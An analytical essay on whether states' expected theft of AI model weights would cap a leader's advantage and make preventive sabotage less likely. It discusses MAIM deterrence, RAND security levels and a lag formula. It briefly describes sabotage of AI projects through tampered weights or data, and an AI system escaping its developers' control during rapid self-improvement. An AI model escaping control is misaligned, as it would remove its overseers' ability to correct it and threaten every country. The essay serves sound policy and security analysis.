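# Would expected theft of AI models cap a state's lead and make preventive strikes less likely?

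## Background: model weights, AI leads and the threat of preventive attack

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model, which gives states a reason to steal the weights and developers a reason to guard them. If advanced AI can give one state a commanding military position, a state that is falling behind may try to wreck the leader's project while it still can. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) builds a theory of deterrence on that worry. Some analysts respond that rivals have less reason to attack if the leader's models will leak anyway.

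### What a thief gets with the weights

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. In training, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the function and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. The numbers at the end of training are the model's weights. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series Situational Awareness describes a model as "just a large file of numbers on a server".

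Copying a model's weights can transfer the result of years of work. RAND (2024), a study of weight security by a US research organisation, explained that a rival who wants to reproduce a model independently needs the computing power, training data and algorithmic refinements that went into it. A rival who steals the weights can skip all three. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated half a cent or less to run a finished model on a thousand tokens (fragments of words). These figures are dated, but they show roughly how much more it can cost to make a model than to use it. The developer still has its own copy after a theft, so it can go on running and improving the model and loses only exclusive possession.

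A thief still has to run the stolen model. According to RAND, this requires computing power for inference (running a trained model) and knowledge of the architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The architecture is easier to obtain than the computing power because it is a small piece of information that many engineers know, and a thief might even infer it from the weights. RAND was mainly concerned with attackers who want to misuse a model, which takes comparatively little hardware. A state that wants to compete with the model's owner needs far more chips, because the number of chips limits how many copies it can run at once. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that works at about 100 times human speed and runs in 10,000 copies. A thief with a tenth of the chips needed for that could run about 1,000 copies.

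Weights also come without the staff, code and accumulated judgement that produced them, so a thief gets one model but not the means of building the next. Writers disagree about how much this matters. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that GPT-4's weights would be of little use to China without knowledge of how the model was built. In a later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) stress that a thief can run a stolen frontier model, adapt it with some further training and extract value from it without any research of its own. Much depends on the model. GPT-4 could not replace a missing research team, but a model that does AI research well might. Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of such a model, because the thief could use it to build its successor.

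### Four routes by which capability leaks

Theft of weights is the most direct route. A hacker, bribed employee or spy copies the file, and the recipient then has the same model as its owner. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. RAND also grades defences against such theft on five security levels. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* cites a Financial Times report that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third level, though Reuters could not verify the report.

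Stealing research secrets gives a thief methods but no model to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these secrets algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, such as a better architecture, a way of cleaning data, a training method or a trick for running models more efficiently. They estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief with the chips, data and engineers to use these insights can build its own models and keep improving them. Secrets are also harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Participants in a workshop behind the study thought that someone could learn some of the most important secrets by overhearing a phone call.

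Distillation copies a model's abilities through its outputs. A developer sends a strong "teacher" model large numbers of questions and trains a "student" model on the answers. The developer does not need the teacher's source code or internal parameters, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling other companies' models without permission is disputed. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and say this significantly shortened the companies' development times. China calls the accusations unfounded and describes distillation as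 common across the industry. The agencies represent one side of a rivalry, so their account of how much the Chinese companies gained calls for some caution. The student may also be less capable than the teacher. Outsiders can distil only models they can question, so they would have to break in to distil a model that its developer keeps for internal use.

When a developer releases a model openly, anyone may download the weights, so no one has to steal them. RAND notes that securing particular copies then has no value. Tom's Hardware reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) that many flagship Chinese models are released this way, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have kept their leading models proprietary. Downloaders still need hardware that can run the model, and the developer may keep its training data and methods private.

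### What it means to be months ahead

Analysts usually measure a lead in AI in time. If one country is eight months ahead of another, the trailing country would need about eight months to match the leader's newest model through its own work. This period is the trailing country's independent lag. It is always an estimate, partly because developers do not show outsiders everything they have built. By the time the trailing country matches today's model, the leader will normally have a better one.

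A one-month lead is worth more when progress is faster. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that AI systems do entirely by themselves, with each generation designing the next. They reason that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. Whether research can speed up this much is an open question, but the possibility explains why strategists worry about gaps that would be trivial in shipbuilding or tank design.

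### Decisive advantage and the nuclear test

A decisive advantage is a position so strong that even nuclear-armed rivals could not effectively resist. A state can have better aircraft, better intelligence and a larger economy than its opponent and still lack such an advantage, because the opponent can threaten to destroy its cities. The threat holds as long as enough of the opponent's nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack and reach their targets. When both sides can make this threat, strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction, or MAD. The usual test of a claimed decisive advantage is therefore whether the state could find and destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons, stop them in flight or keep the rivals from using them.

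*Superintelligence Strategy* makes the same distinction in different terms. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue adversaries in most kinds of conflict while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. The paper's examples include new generations of drones and a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance, and only this would count as a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways AI might help a state gain such a monopoly. Better sensors and analysis could make the ocean "transparent" and expose missile submarines, and similar methods might locate mobile launchers on land. A far better missile defence could intercept any surviving missiles. Elaborate deception could leave a government unsure whether it was under attack. The paper presents these as possibilities and does not estimate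 how long any of them would take to develop and deploy.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A state launches a pre-emptive attack when it believes a rival will attack within hours or days and wants to strike first. A preventive strike is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. No attack is under way, and the rival may not be planning one, but the attacker expects to be worse off if it waits. Sabotage can serve the same purpose by covert or limited means, short of open military attack.

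Some preventive attacks were considered in the nuclear age but never carried out. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

Writers on AI do not always distinguish preemption from prevention. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later defence of the 2025 proposal, describes the sabotage of a rival's AI project as "preemption" and compares it with American efforts against Iran's nuclear development. On the definitions above both are preventive, since the target is a capability still under construction. The distinction matters because a government that fears a weaker position next year, rather than an attack tomorrow, has time to consider alternatives to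 a strike, such as negotiating, working harder at its own programme, or stealing the rival's model.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Its central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They claim that any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. They present this partly as a description, since they think the major powers are already vulnerable to one another in this way, and partly as a policy, since they want governments to acknowledge and preserve this vulnerability.

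MAIM's name echoes MAD, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while under MAIM the rival acts first and disables the project. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage, because the prospect of losing the project is the deterrent.

Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons a state might act against a rival's AI project. First, the rival might succeed and keep control of a vastly more powerful AI. It could then develop new weapons faster than anyone else and perhaps undo nuclear deterrence, and no promise of peaceful use would reassure its competitors. Second, the rival might lose control of what it builds, and an AI system that escapes control could threaten every country, including the rival's allies. Hendrycks and colleagues think the danger is greatest during an intelligence recursion, when people would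 supervise the work least, and they treat a recursion as a natural threshold for sabotage.

Their ladder of responses starts with espionage, such as reading a developer's internal messages, compromising its staff's phones and learning where the important machines are. Covert sabotage comes next. Insiders might tamper with training data or weights, and hackers might quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Their model for this is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium-enrichment equipment. Above that are overt cyberattacks on data centres, their cooling systems or the power plants that supply them. Physical attacks on the same targets follow, though the authors consider these likely unnecessary. The top of the ladder is broader hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. Their example ladder lists the theft of model weights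 as covert sabotage, although theft by itself disables nothing.

The proposal depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it open to hackers and insiders. They recommend that states agree not to fortify their projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972. They also recommend that states build data centres far from cities and accept inspections, so that rivals need not guess what a facility is for.

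Critics doubt that the threat of attack would deter a state from pursuing its AI project. The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state which gives up its project under threat loses roughly as much as it would if it were attacked, so it may as well continue. David Abecassis argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, leaving no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that having to spend heavily on protection would slow even a determined state.

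### The usual pair, and an invented one

Discussions of this kind usually focus on the United States and China because they lead in advanced AI and, the critics Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney estimate, are probably only months apart. Both have nuclear weapons, and each has intelligence services capable of stealing from the other's laboratories or sabotaging them.

In a simplified example, two invented states, Leader and Rival, both have nuclear weapons. Leader has just completed the most capable AI model in the world, and Rival is some months behind. Rival can continue its own research, steal Leader's weights, sabotage Leader's project or attack it openly. Leader has to decide how heavily to guard the weights and how fast to push ahead.

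## Putting the argument in a form that can be tested

Several writers have suggested that theft might keep the peace, because a state that can steal the leader's model will not stay far behind. Most mention the idea in passing, they use it for different purposes, and none spells out every step of the argument.

### Who has made the argument

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build superintelligence (AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly every mental task) defeats its own purpose. For the sake of argument, they grant the racers' assumptions that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and know what is at stake. On those assumptions, an American project threatens the survival of every nuclear-armed rival. A rival might attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeds, gambling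 that it could keep the war limited, or it might steal the project's research and weights. The United States therefore faces a dilemma, because rivals may keep pace if espionage works, and the project may provoke military intervention if it doesn't.

Katzke and Futerman are not reassured by the first possibility, because a leaky project would help the adversaries it was supposed to beat. Someone facing the same dilemma whose main fear is war could prefer the leak. Katzke and Futerman are cautious about how much a thief would gain, and expect theft to cancel "some of the lead". They also accept that a rival might not attack if it thought it could win the race, but they think this would require a race so close that neither side could spare any effort for safety.

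In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney bring up theft to question whether the first state with superintelligence would dominate the world. Domination requires a wide gap between the leader and everyone else, and they doubt that such a gap will open, partly because progress may come without sudden jumps and partly because China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Stolen models could keep China competitive even if its own industry fell behind. They add that AI may greatly improve both hacking and defence against it, so theft may not stay this easy. They do not discuss in this passage whether a state that can steal is less likely to strike.

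Delaney makes that connection in a later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which lists reasons why China might not attack American AI projects. One is that China may be confident that it can follow quickly. If AI progress is fairly slow, or if China can still steal weights after AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, the United States may never have a large lead. The United States would then have no decisive advantage, and China would have no need to attack. This is the fullest statement of the argument, but Delaney is collecting the best points on each side and says he does not endorse all of them.

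Some defenders of MAIM accept part of the reasoning. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On this view, the hope of theft helps deter such a country from starting a war.

In *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jordan applies similar reasoning to the race itself. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, and few people would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build a sufficiently advanced AI could dominate the rest, so everyone would have a strong reason to race. Between these extremes, easier theft makes winning less valuable and losing less bad.

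Jordan noticed a problem with this. States could almost certainly steal from the leading laboratories, yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion in its last funding round with the explicit goal of building such an AI. One possible explanation is that theft threatens a military lead more than it threatens a business. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, points out that a state like Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to undercut OpenAI by selling access to a stolen model. Investors may therefore expect a good return even if a foreign government copies the model. Their willingness to invest is weak evidence about whether a government would pay for a military lead it expected to lose.

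### Is theft a kind of maiming?

A defender of MAIM replied in the comments beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article. The commenter probably helped write *Superintelligence Strategy*, since the reply refers to what "we discuss" in it. The commenter concedes that the gap in capability is what threatens a rival, whatever the leader's absolute level, and that neither side has much incentive to maim the other's project if both are confident that the gap will stay small. But the commenter adds that stealing weights is "arguably a type of maiming attack", because it narrows the gap.

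This is partly a question of definition, but the definition affects what a theft would be evidence for. Suppose Rival steals Leader's model and does not attack its data centres. If theft is a form of maiming, Rival has behaved as MAIM predicts and chosen one of the milder options. If sabotage has to disrupt a project, Rival has used an alternative to sabotage, which supports the argument that theft makes attacks less likely.

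Sabotage narrows the gap between the leader and its rival by delaying the leader's model, while theft does so by giving the rival an equally good model sooner. Sabotage may end the leader's whole project. A leader that expects only theft has a much weaker reason to stop, because it will keep its own copy of the model. Counting theft as maiming therefore makes MAIM easier to confirm but weaker as a deterrent.

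The commenter also warns that a short lead in time may still be a large lead in capability if AI research speeds up, so any test of the argument needs a separate estimate of how long a lead must last to be decisive.

### Six premises

Written out in full for Leader and Rival, the argument has six premises.

1. Theft is likely. Rival can probably copy the weights of Leader's best model despite Leader's defences. (A fact about technology.)
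2. Both sides expect theft. Leader and Rival each believe that Rival will get the weights. (A belief.)
3. Theft comes in time. Rival gets the weights early enough to catch up before Leader's lead becomes decisive. (A fact about technology.)
4. The thief can use what it steals. Rival has the chips and the skill to run the model at a scale that matters. (A fact about technology.)
5. A short lead is not decisive. Leader cannot turn a lead of a few months into a decisive advantage. (A fact about technology.)
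6. Fear of a decisive lead is what drives strikes. Rival would attack Leader's project mainly because it expects Leader to become overwhelmingly powerful. (A claim about Rival's beliefs and motives.)

If the four facts about technology hold, theft caps Leader's lead, even if nobody in either government realises it. The further conclusion that Rival has less reason to strike also depends on the expectation of theft and the claim about motives. The argument does not rule out a strike, because Rival could have other reasons to attack, such as the fear that Leader will lose control of its AI.

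The claim that theft is likely currently has the most support. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), a US policy organisation, reported that participants in discussions of AI and cyber risk were concerned that many laboratories still have security closer to that of a university or a start-up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) places the leading companies at the second or third of RAND's five security levels and argues that quick fixes over a few months are very unlikely to bring them to the fourth or fifth. The paper concludes that a huge lead is unlikely if well-resourced states can steal models and have the skill to use and improve them.

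The same paper treats sabotage as a separate obstacle to a decisive lead. A trailing state could steal the leader's model and also damage its data centres. Expected theft therefore reduces the risk of attack only if a state that can steal the model feels less need for sabotage. Katzke and Futerman describe theft as something rivals might do instead of attacking, but they offer no evidence about how states choose between them. Whether theft replaces sabotage depends heavily on the premise about motives. A stolen model may satisfy Rival if it only wants to avoid falling too far behind, but if it wants to get ahead, it has reason both to steal the model and to slow Leader down.

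Beliefs are listed separately because Rival acts on what it thinks is true. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They warn that American AI development could raise the risk of preventive attack merely by appearing threatening, even if a decisive advantage is technically impossible. They also note that rivals may expect any American advantage to be temporary, either because the rivals will catch up in AI or because they will gain some other strategic strength. Such rivals would need less reassurance. Expected theft is one reason a rival might expect to catch up.

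Rival also has to form this expectation early. A preventive strike is most useful before Leader finishes its model, when there are no finished weights to steal. At that point Rival can only predict that it will steal them, that they will arrive in time, that it will be able to run them, and that Leader's short lead will do no lasting harm. A mistake about any of these predictions could undo the calming effect. For example, if Rival expects to get the weights but wrongly believes it has too few chips to use them, it will be about as frightened as a state that cannot steal them.

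The claim about what drives strikes is harder to check than the claims about security. Patell and Guest note that writers disagree dramatically about how likely preventive conflict over AI is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme and Burdette and colleagues at the low one. If the low estimates are right, expected theft may still cap a state's lead, but it can do little to reduce the risk of war because that risk is already low.

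All six premises may be unlikely to hold together even if each is likely on its own. Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and gives them probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each conditional on the earlier ones, for a combined probability of roughly 25 per cent. On the same basis, giving each of the six premises above an 80 per cent chance yields about 26 per cent for the whole set, and 90 per cent each yields about 53 per cent. These products are the chance that every premise holds completely, and a partial failure might leave some of the effect intact. For example, a Rival that was only fairly confident of stealing the model might still be somewhat less inclined to attack.

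### The cap condition

Five quantities, all in months, turn the premises about technology into arithmetic. The base-case values are invented for illustration and are not forecasts.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Base case |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Independent lag | Months Rival would need to match Leader's new model by its own work | 12 |
| S | Theft lag | Months between the completion of the model and the moment Rival holds its weights | 3 |
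| A | Absorption time | Months Rival needs to put the stolen model to use at a scale that matters | 2 |
| E | Effective lead | Months until Rival fields an equal of the model | 5 |
| D | Decisive lead | Shortest lead that would let Leader gain a decisive advantage | 9 |

Count the months from the day Leader completes its model. Rival can field an equal in two ways. Its own researchers would get there after L months. Alternatively, its spies would deliver the weights after S months and its engineers would need another A months to put them to use, for a total of S + A. Rival can try both at once, and it catches up when the quicker one succeeds. The effective lead is therefore:

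E = the smaller of L and S + A

Leader gains a decisive advantage if its lead lasts at least D months. Its lead falls short of that if Rival catches up sooner, which gives the cap condition:

E < D

In the base case, S + A is 3 + 2 = 5 months and L is 12 months, so E is 5. That is four months less than the 9 Leader needs, so the cap condition holds. Without theft, Rival relies only on its own research and E is 12. Leader then keeps its lead three months longer than it needs, and the condition fails.

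Theft makes this difference only when S + A is less than D and L is at least D. If Rival's own researchers could match the model in eight months, Leader would have no decisive lead for theft to prevent. If S + A were 10, theft would shorten Leader's lead from 12 months to 10, but Leader needs only nine. A high likelihood of theft is therefore not enough, because even a certain theft would come too late if Rival got the weights in month 8 and could not use them until month 10.

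The base case leaves some room for error. If the other numbers stay the same, the condition holds for any theft lag under seven months, any absorption time under six months, or any decisive lead over five months. An OpenAI paper on AI and international security discusses similar factors, including capability thresholds that upset deterrence, the resources that determine who can keep up, and the paths by which advantages spread and wear away. These correspond roughly to D, A and S.

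### What the formula leaves out

The effective lead applies to a single model, and Leader will keep building new ones. If Rival steals every new model on the same schedule, it stays about five months behind and the cap condition holds each time. If Leader tightens its security after the first theft, Rival has to match the next model through its own research. The stolen model might speed up that research, so the independent lag might be shorter than 12 months, but Rival could no longer count on catching up in five. In the MAIM defender's reply, the incentive to maim may fall only if the gap stays small "through the entire process of development", a much stronger condition than one successful theft.

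A theft can also be partial. Rival might get an older version of the model, some of Leader's research methods, or a weaker copy made by distillation. In the formula, a theft matters only if it brings forward the date when Rival has a model equal to Leader's new one, and a partial theft can bring that date forward by surprisingly little.

Suppose that in month 3 Rival steals an older version of the new model, and that getting from the older version to the new one would take Rival six months of its own work. Rival would have reached the older version's level by itself in month 6. It needs two months to absorb the stolen version, so it gets there in month 5, one month sooner. It then finishes the remaining six months of work in month 11, which is too late to prevent a decisive lead of nine months. This assumes that Rival's research proceeds at the same speed as before. A stolen model good enough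 at AI research to help with the remaining work could save Rival much more time.

Delaney notes, as a counterpoint to the theft argument, that China's shortage of computing power may keep it from competing even with the same models as the United States. In the formula, this shortage has to be counted as part of absorption time, under the phrase "at a scale that matters" in its definition. If Rival needs a year to obtain enough chips, A is at least 12 months and theft no longer helps. If Rival can never obtain enough, it never completes the theft route. Anyone using the formula has to decide what scale is enough, which may depend on whether Rival wants to protect its nuclear forces or match Leader's whole research effort.

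The formula also uses single numbers, though both governments would have a range of guesses. Suppose Rival thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of stealing the model on the base-case schedule and a 20 per cent chance of failing completely. Its effective lag is 5 months in the first case and 12 in the second, which averages 6.4. That is well below 9, but Rival still faces a one-in-five chance that Leader gains a decisive advantage. The probability that E is smaller than D is therefore more useful to Rival than the average. Whether Rival would accept the remaining risk depends on what it would lose by attacking and how likely the attack would be to succeed.

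The decisive lead, D, is probably the hardest of these quantities for Rival to estimate. Delaney points out that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is far harder than using spies to follow its development. Rival's intelligence services might learn how far ahead Leader is and how well it guards its weights, and still have little idea what Leader could do with a nine-month lead. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that a decisive advantage is possible. If it is not, no lead is long enough and the cap condition holds with or without theft. But a Rival that could not rule out a decisive advantage would still have to guess at D, and if frightened it might guess too low.

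Each side can also be wrong about whether the cap condition holds, because it lacks information the other has. Leader may not know whether Rival has an agent inside its laboratory, and Rival may not know how Leader has changed its defences or what weapons it hopes to develop. If Rival loses a valuable agent and concludes that it can no longer steal the model, when in fact another route is still open, it will expect Leader's lead to last 12 months and may consider an attack it does not need. If Leader secretly secures its weights while Rival still expects to have them by month 3, Rival may see no reason to act, even though the theft will not happen.

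## Estimating when a rival would obtain the weights

In the base case, the theft lag, S, is three months. The cap condition fails once S reaches seven months, because S + A then equals the nine-month decisive lead. The useful estimate is therefore the chance of a theft before month seven.

Outsiders cannot observe S directly, but they can consider how well a laboratory guards its weights, how much effort a rival state would put into stealing them, and which past thefts have come to light.

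### RAND's attackers and security levels

Most estimates use the scale that RAND published in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts, including security staff from government and leading AI companies. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources and skill behind an operation. It then defined five security levels, each of which should stop the matching class and all weaker ones.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Typical case |
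|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | An individual trying his luck |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | Ransomware gangs and mass scams that go after easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | A well-funded group with no state behind it, or a disgruntled employee |
| 4 | Capable states, in an ordinary operation | A state that wants the weights but has more urgent targets |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | A leading power that devotes large teams and budgets to this one target |

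The classes describe operations, so one state can fall into different classes depending on how much it wants the target. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, says the fourth level might be enough for a company that ranks 400th on China's list of targets. He thinks the leading AI companies need the fifth, because he expects top states to give them a much higher priority. Rival belongs in the top class too, since a state that fears a decisive disadvantage would presumably spend heavily on this one target.

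RAND intended even the fifth level to stop most but not all top-priority operations by leading states. Its experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed about states. Some thought third-level measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state. The scale is therefore least certain for state attackers, the category that matters for Rival.

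RAND also scored how feasible various kinds of attack are for each class, from 1 to 5. These scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic security, so they are not the odds of a theft from a leading AI laboratory.

### Where the leading laboratories stand

Public estimates come from people who work with the laboratories and from leaks to the press. Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most laboratories were between the second and third security levels. Fifteen months later, in *Security*, Thiergart (2025) thought most leading laboratories were finishing the second level or settling into the third. She thought a few of the most advanced had perhaps begun some fourth-level work, and some others were far behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want to give American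 laboratories the option of fifth-level security.

The Financial Times put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third level, citing two people familiar with the companies' grades, according to Daily Sabah in December 2026. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the same report but places both companies below that level. Different people made these judgements by different methods, so they cannot establish a precise trend. But none of them puts a leading laboratory firmly at the fourth level, which a laboratory would need to withstand even an ordinary operation by a capable state.

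Both companies responded to the report, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*. OpenAI called the security of its models a core priority and pointed to several layers of protection. Anthropic accepted that it needed to invest more in defending against advanced state threats. Its admission is fairly good evidence of a weakness, since a company about to sell to cautious customers gains little by exaggerating its security problems. But the admission also helps Anthropic's case for government support.

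A laboratory's security for its most sensitive models may be improving faster than its overall grade suggests. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) summarises an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November 2026. Amodei wrote that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make their weights harder to steal, and that it has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and begun replacing outside software with its own. These are the company's own claims, and in-house software is not always safer, because more people look for flaws in widely used programs. Still, if the isolation works, S is longer for Anthropic's most sensitive models than for the rest.

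### From a security level to a date

A security level roughly indicates whether an attack would succeed, but not when. S depends largely on what Rival did before Leader finished the model. If Rival's spies already have access to the laboratory, they may be able to copy the weights soon after training ends. If Rival starts looking for a way in only once the model is finished, S includes the whole search. RAND offers some reason to expect Rival to prepare in advance. States build reusable tools and access, so each further operation costs them much less than the first, and most of their intrusions go undiscovered for years.

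Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. Suppose Rival makes one serious attempt a month, each with a 20 per cent chance of delivering the weights at the end of that month. Six attempts fall before month seven, when the cap fails. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.74

or about 74 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance each month, the figure is only about 26 per cent within six months, although it climbs to about 71 per cent over two years. An analyst who says that theft is "likely" on the strength of the two-year figure would be right about the theft and wrong about the cap.

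This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which overstates Rival's chances. A failed attempt may alert Leader, and may also be a sign that the defences are better than Rival thought. Suppose Rival thinks it is equally likely to face weak defences, which each attempt has a 40 per cent chance of beating, or strong ones, which it can never beat. The average chance per attempt is still 20 per cent, but the chance of success within six months falls from 74 to about 48 per cent, because repeated attempts don't help against the strong defences.

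The size of the file also affects how long a theft takes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If a laboratory limited the data leaving its most sensitive systems to 10 gigabytes a day, a thief using that connection would need about 200 days to copy the file. A limit of 5 gigabytes a day would double that to about 400 days. Such a limit alone can push S past the threshold if the thief cannot get round it.

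### The public record of thefts

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, identified no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The leaks of Meta and Mistral models that RAND counted do not contradict this, because they came from outsiders with whom the companies had shared the weights.

Several people believe that states have already stolen weights, though no one can prove it. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected this had happened. War on the Rocks (2025) cites an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, an American firm that has studied AI risks for the US government. Gladstone AI judged that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to critical intellectual property, including model weights and architectures, but this judgement does not identify a model that China has copied.

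Most of the better-documented incidents involve something other than weights. Thiergart mentions an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, reports that friendly testers got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging service. An intruder there might learn research secrets but would still be far from copying the company's models. The American agencies' accusations against Chinese companies in 2026 concerned distillation. The December 2026 coverage of OpenAI and Anthropic described weak defences but no confirmed theft.

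A lack of public reports is weak evidence that no state has stolen model weights. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Ladish similarly notes that most of the targets on leaked US National Security Agency lists do not appear among publicly known attacks.

The absence of reported thefts is weak evidence that none occurred if thefts are likely to stay secret. If an analyst thinks there is an even chance that some state stole a leading model's weights last year, and that such a theft would have a 10 per cent chance of becoming public by now, hearing of no theft should lower the estimate from 50 to about 47 per cent. If a theft had an 80 per cent chance of becoming public, the estimate should fall to about 17 per cent. The lack of reports is therefore much better evidence against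 open leaks, which people notice as soon as strangers start downloading the file, than against theft by an intelligence service that keeps the file to itself.

Some laboratories may be too reassured by the absence of visible copies of their models. The Washington Times (2024) reports that, according to an insider who spoke to Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, one laboratory's security official was unconcerned about Chinese theft because no model resembling the laboratory's work had appeared in China. Jeremie Harris, also of Gladstone AI, paraphrased the reasoning as an assumption that thieves would put their results on public leaderboards. But a state with a stolen model has good reason to hide it, because an obvious copy would prompt the victim to look for the leak. It could use the model for military or intelligence work and never give it to its own companies.

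The behaviour of Chinese companies is weak evidence the other way. US agencies allege that these companies spent two years extracting American models' abilities by asking the models questions. If so, the companies probably did not have the weights of those models. Chinese intelligence could have had the weights without sharing them, so this is better evidence about the companies than about the state.

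### Whether theft is inevitable

People who think a determined state would always succeed can point to a long list of breaches. The victims RAND lists include American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. Ladish adds 22 million American security-clearance records and the designs of the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone had cost the United States more than $50 billion. He thinks advanced states can break into almost any target, although the cost forces them to choose among them. An AI laboratory is also unusually hard to defend because it combines complicated software, specialised hardware and many suppliers, any of which may have flaws.

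These examples show that valuable secrets often get out, but they include only successes. Failed thefts rarely make the news, so the examples are no basis for estimating how often a determined state fails.

The policy researcher Miles Brundage makes the best-developed case on the other side in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, though he concedes most of what the pessimists say about the present. He agrees that an attacker needs to succeed only once. He expects very powerful systems soon, and he thinks companies' own security efforts won't stop sophisticated states from stealing them, because companies compete too closely to accept measures that halve the speed of their research. He also doubts that anyone can protect most research secrets.

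Brundage thinks weights are different because they are large and few people need direct access to them. Customers need only a model's answers, and even most researchers can query or adjust a model without having the file. A laboratory could therefore keep the weights inside a data centre and restrict what kinds of data go in and out, and how fast. Several people would have to approve any transfer, guards would protect the building, and skilled testers would repeatedly try to break in. Brundage's target is a system in which stealing a model costs much more than making an equal one. This standard is lower than perfect security, and it fits the cap condition well because a rival gains nothing from theft that is slower than research.

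He answers the list of breaches with examples of things that people have protected. Terrorists have never stolen and used a nuclear weapon, even though states keep these weapons ready for use. The cryptographic keys that internet commerce depends on are worth billions of dollars to a thief, and their owners routinely keep them safe. Keys are the closer comparison to model weights, since both are files that many people rely on and few need to see. But a key is tiny, and a dedicated device can store and use it without ever releasing it. Running a large model takes many chips working together, and the same protection is harder to build at that scale.

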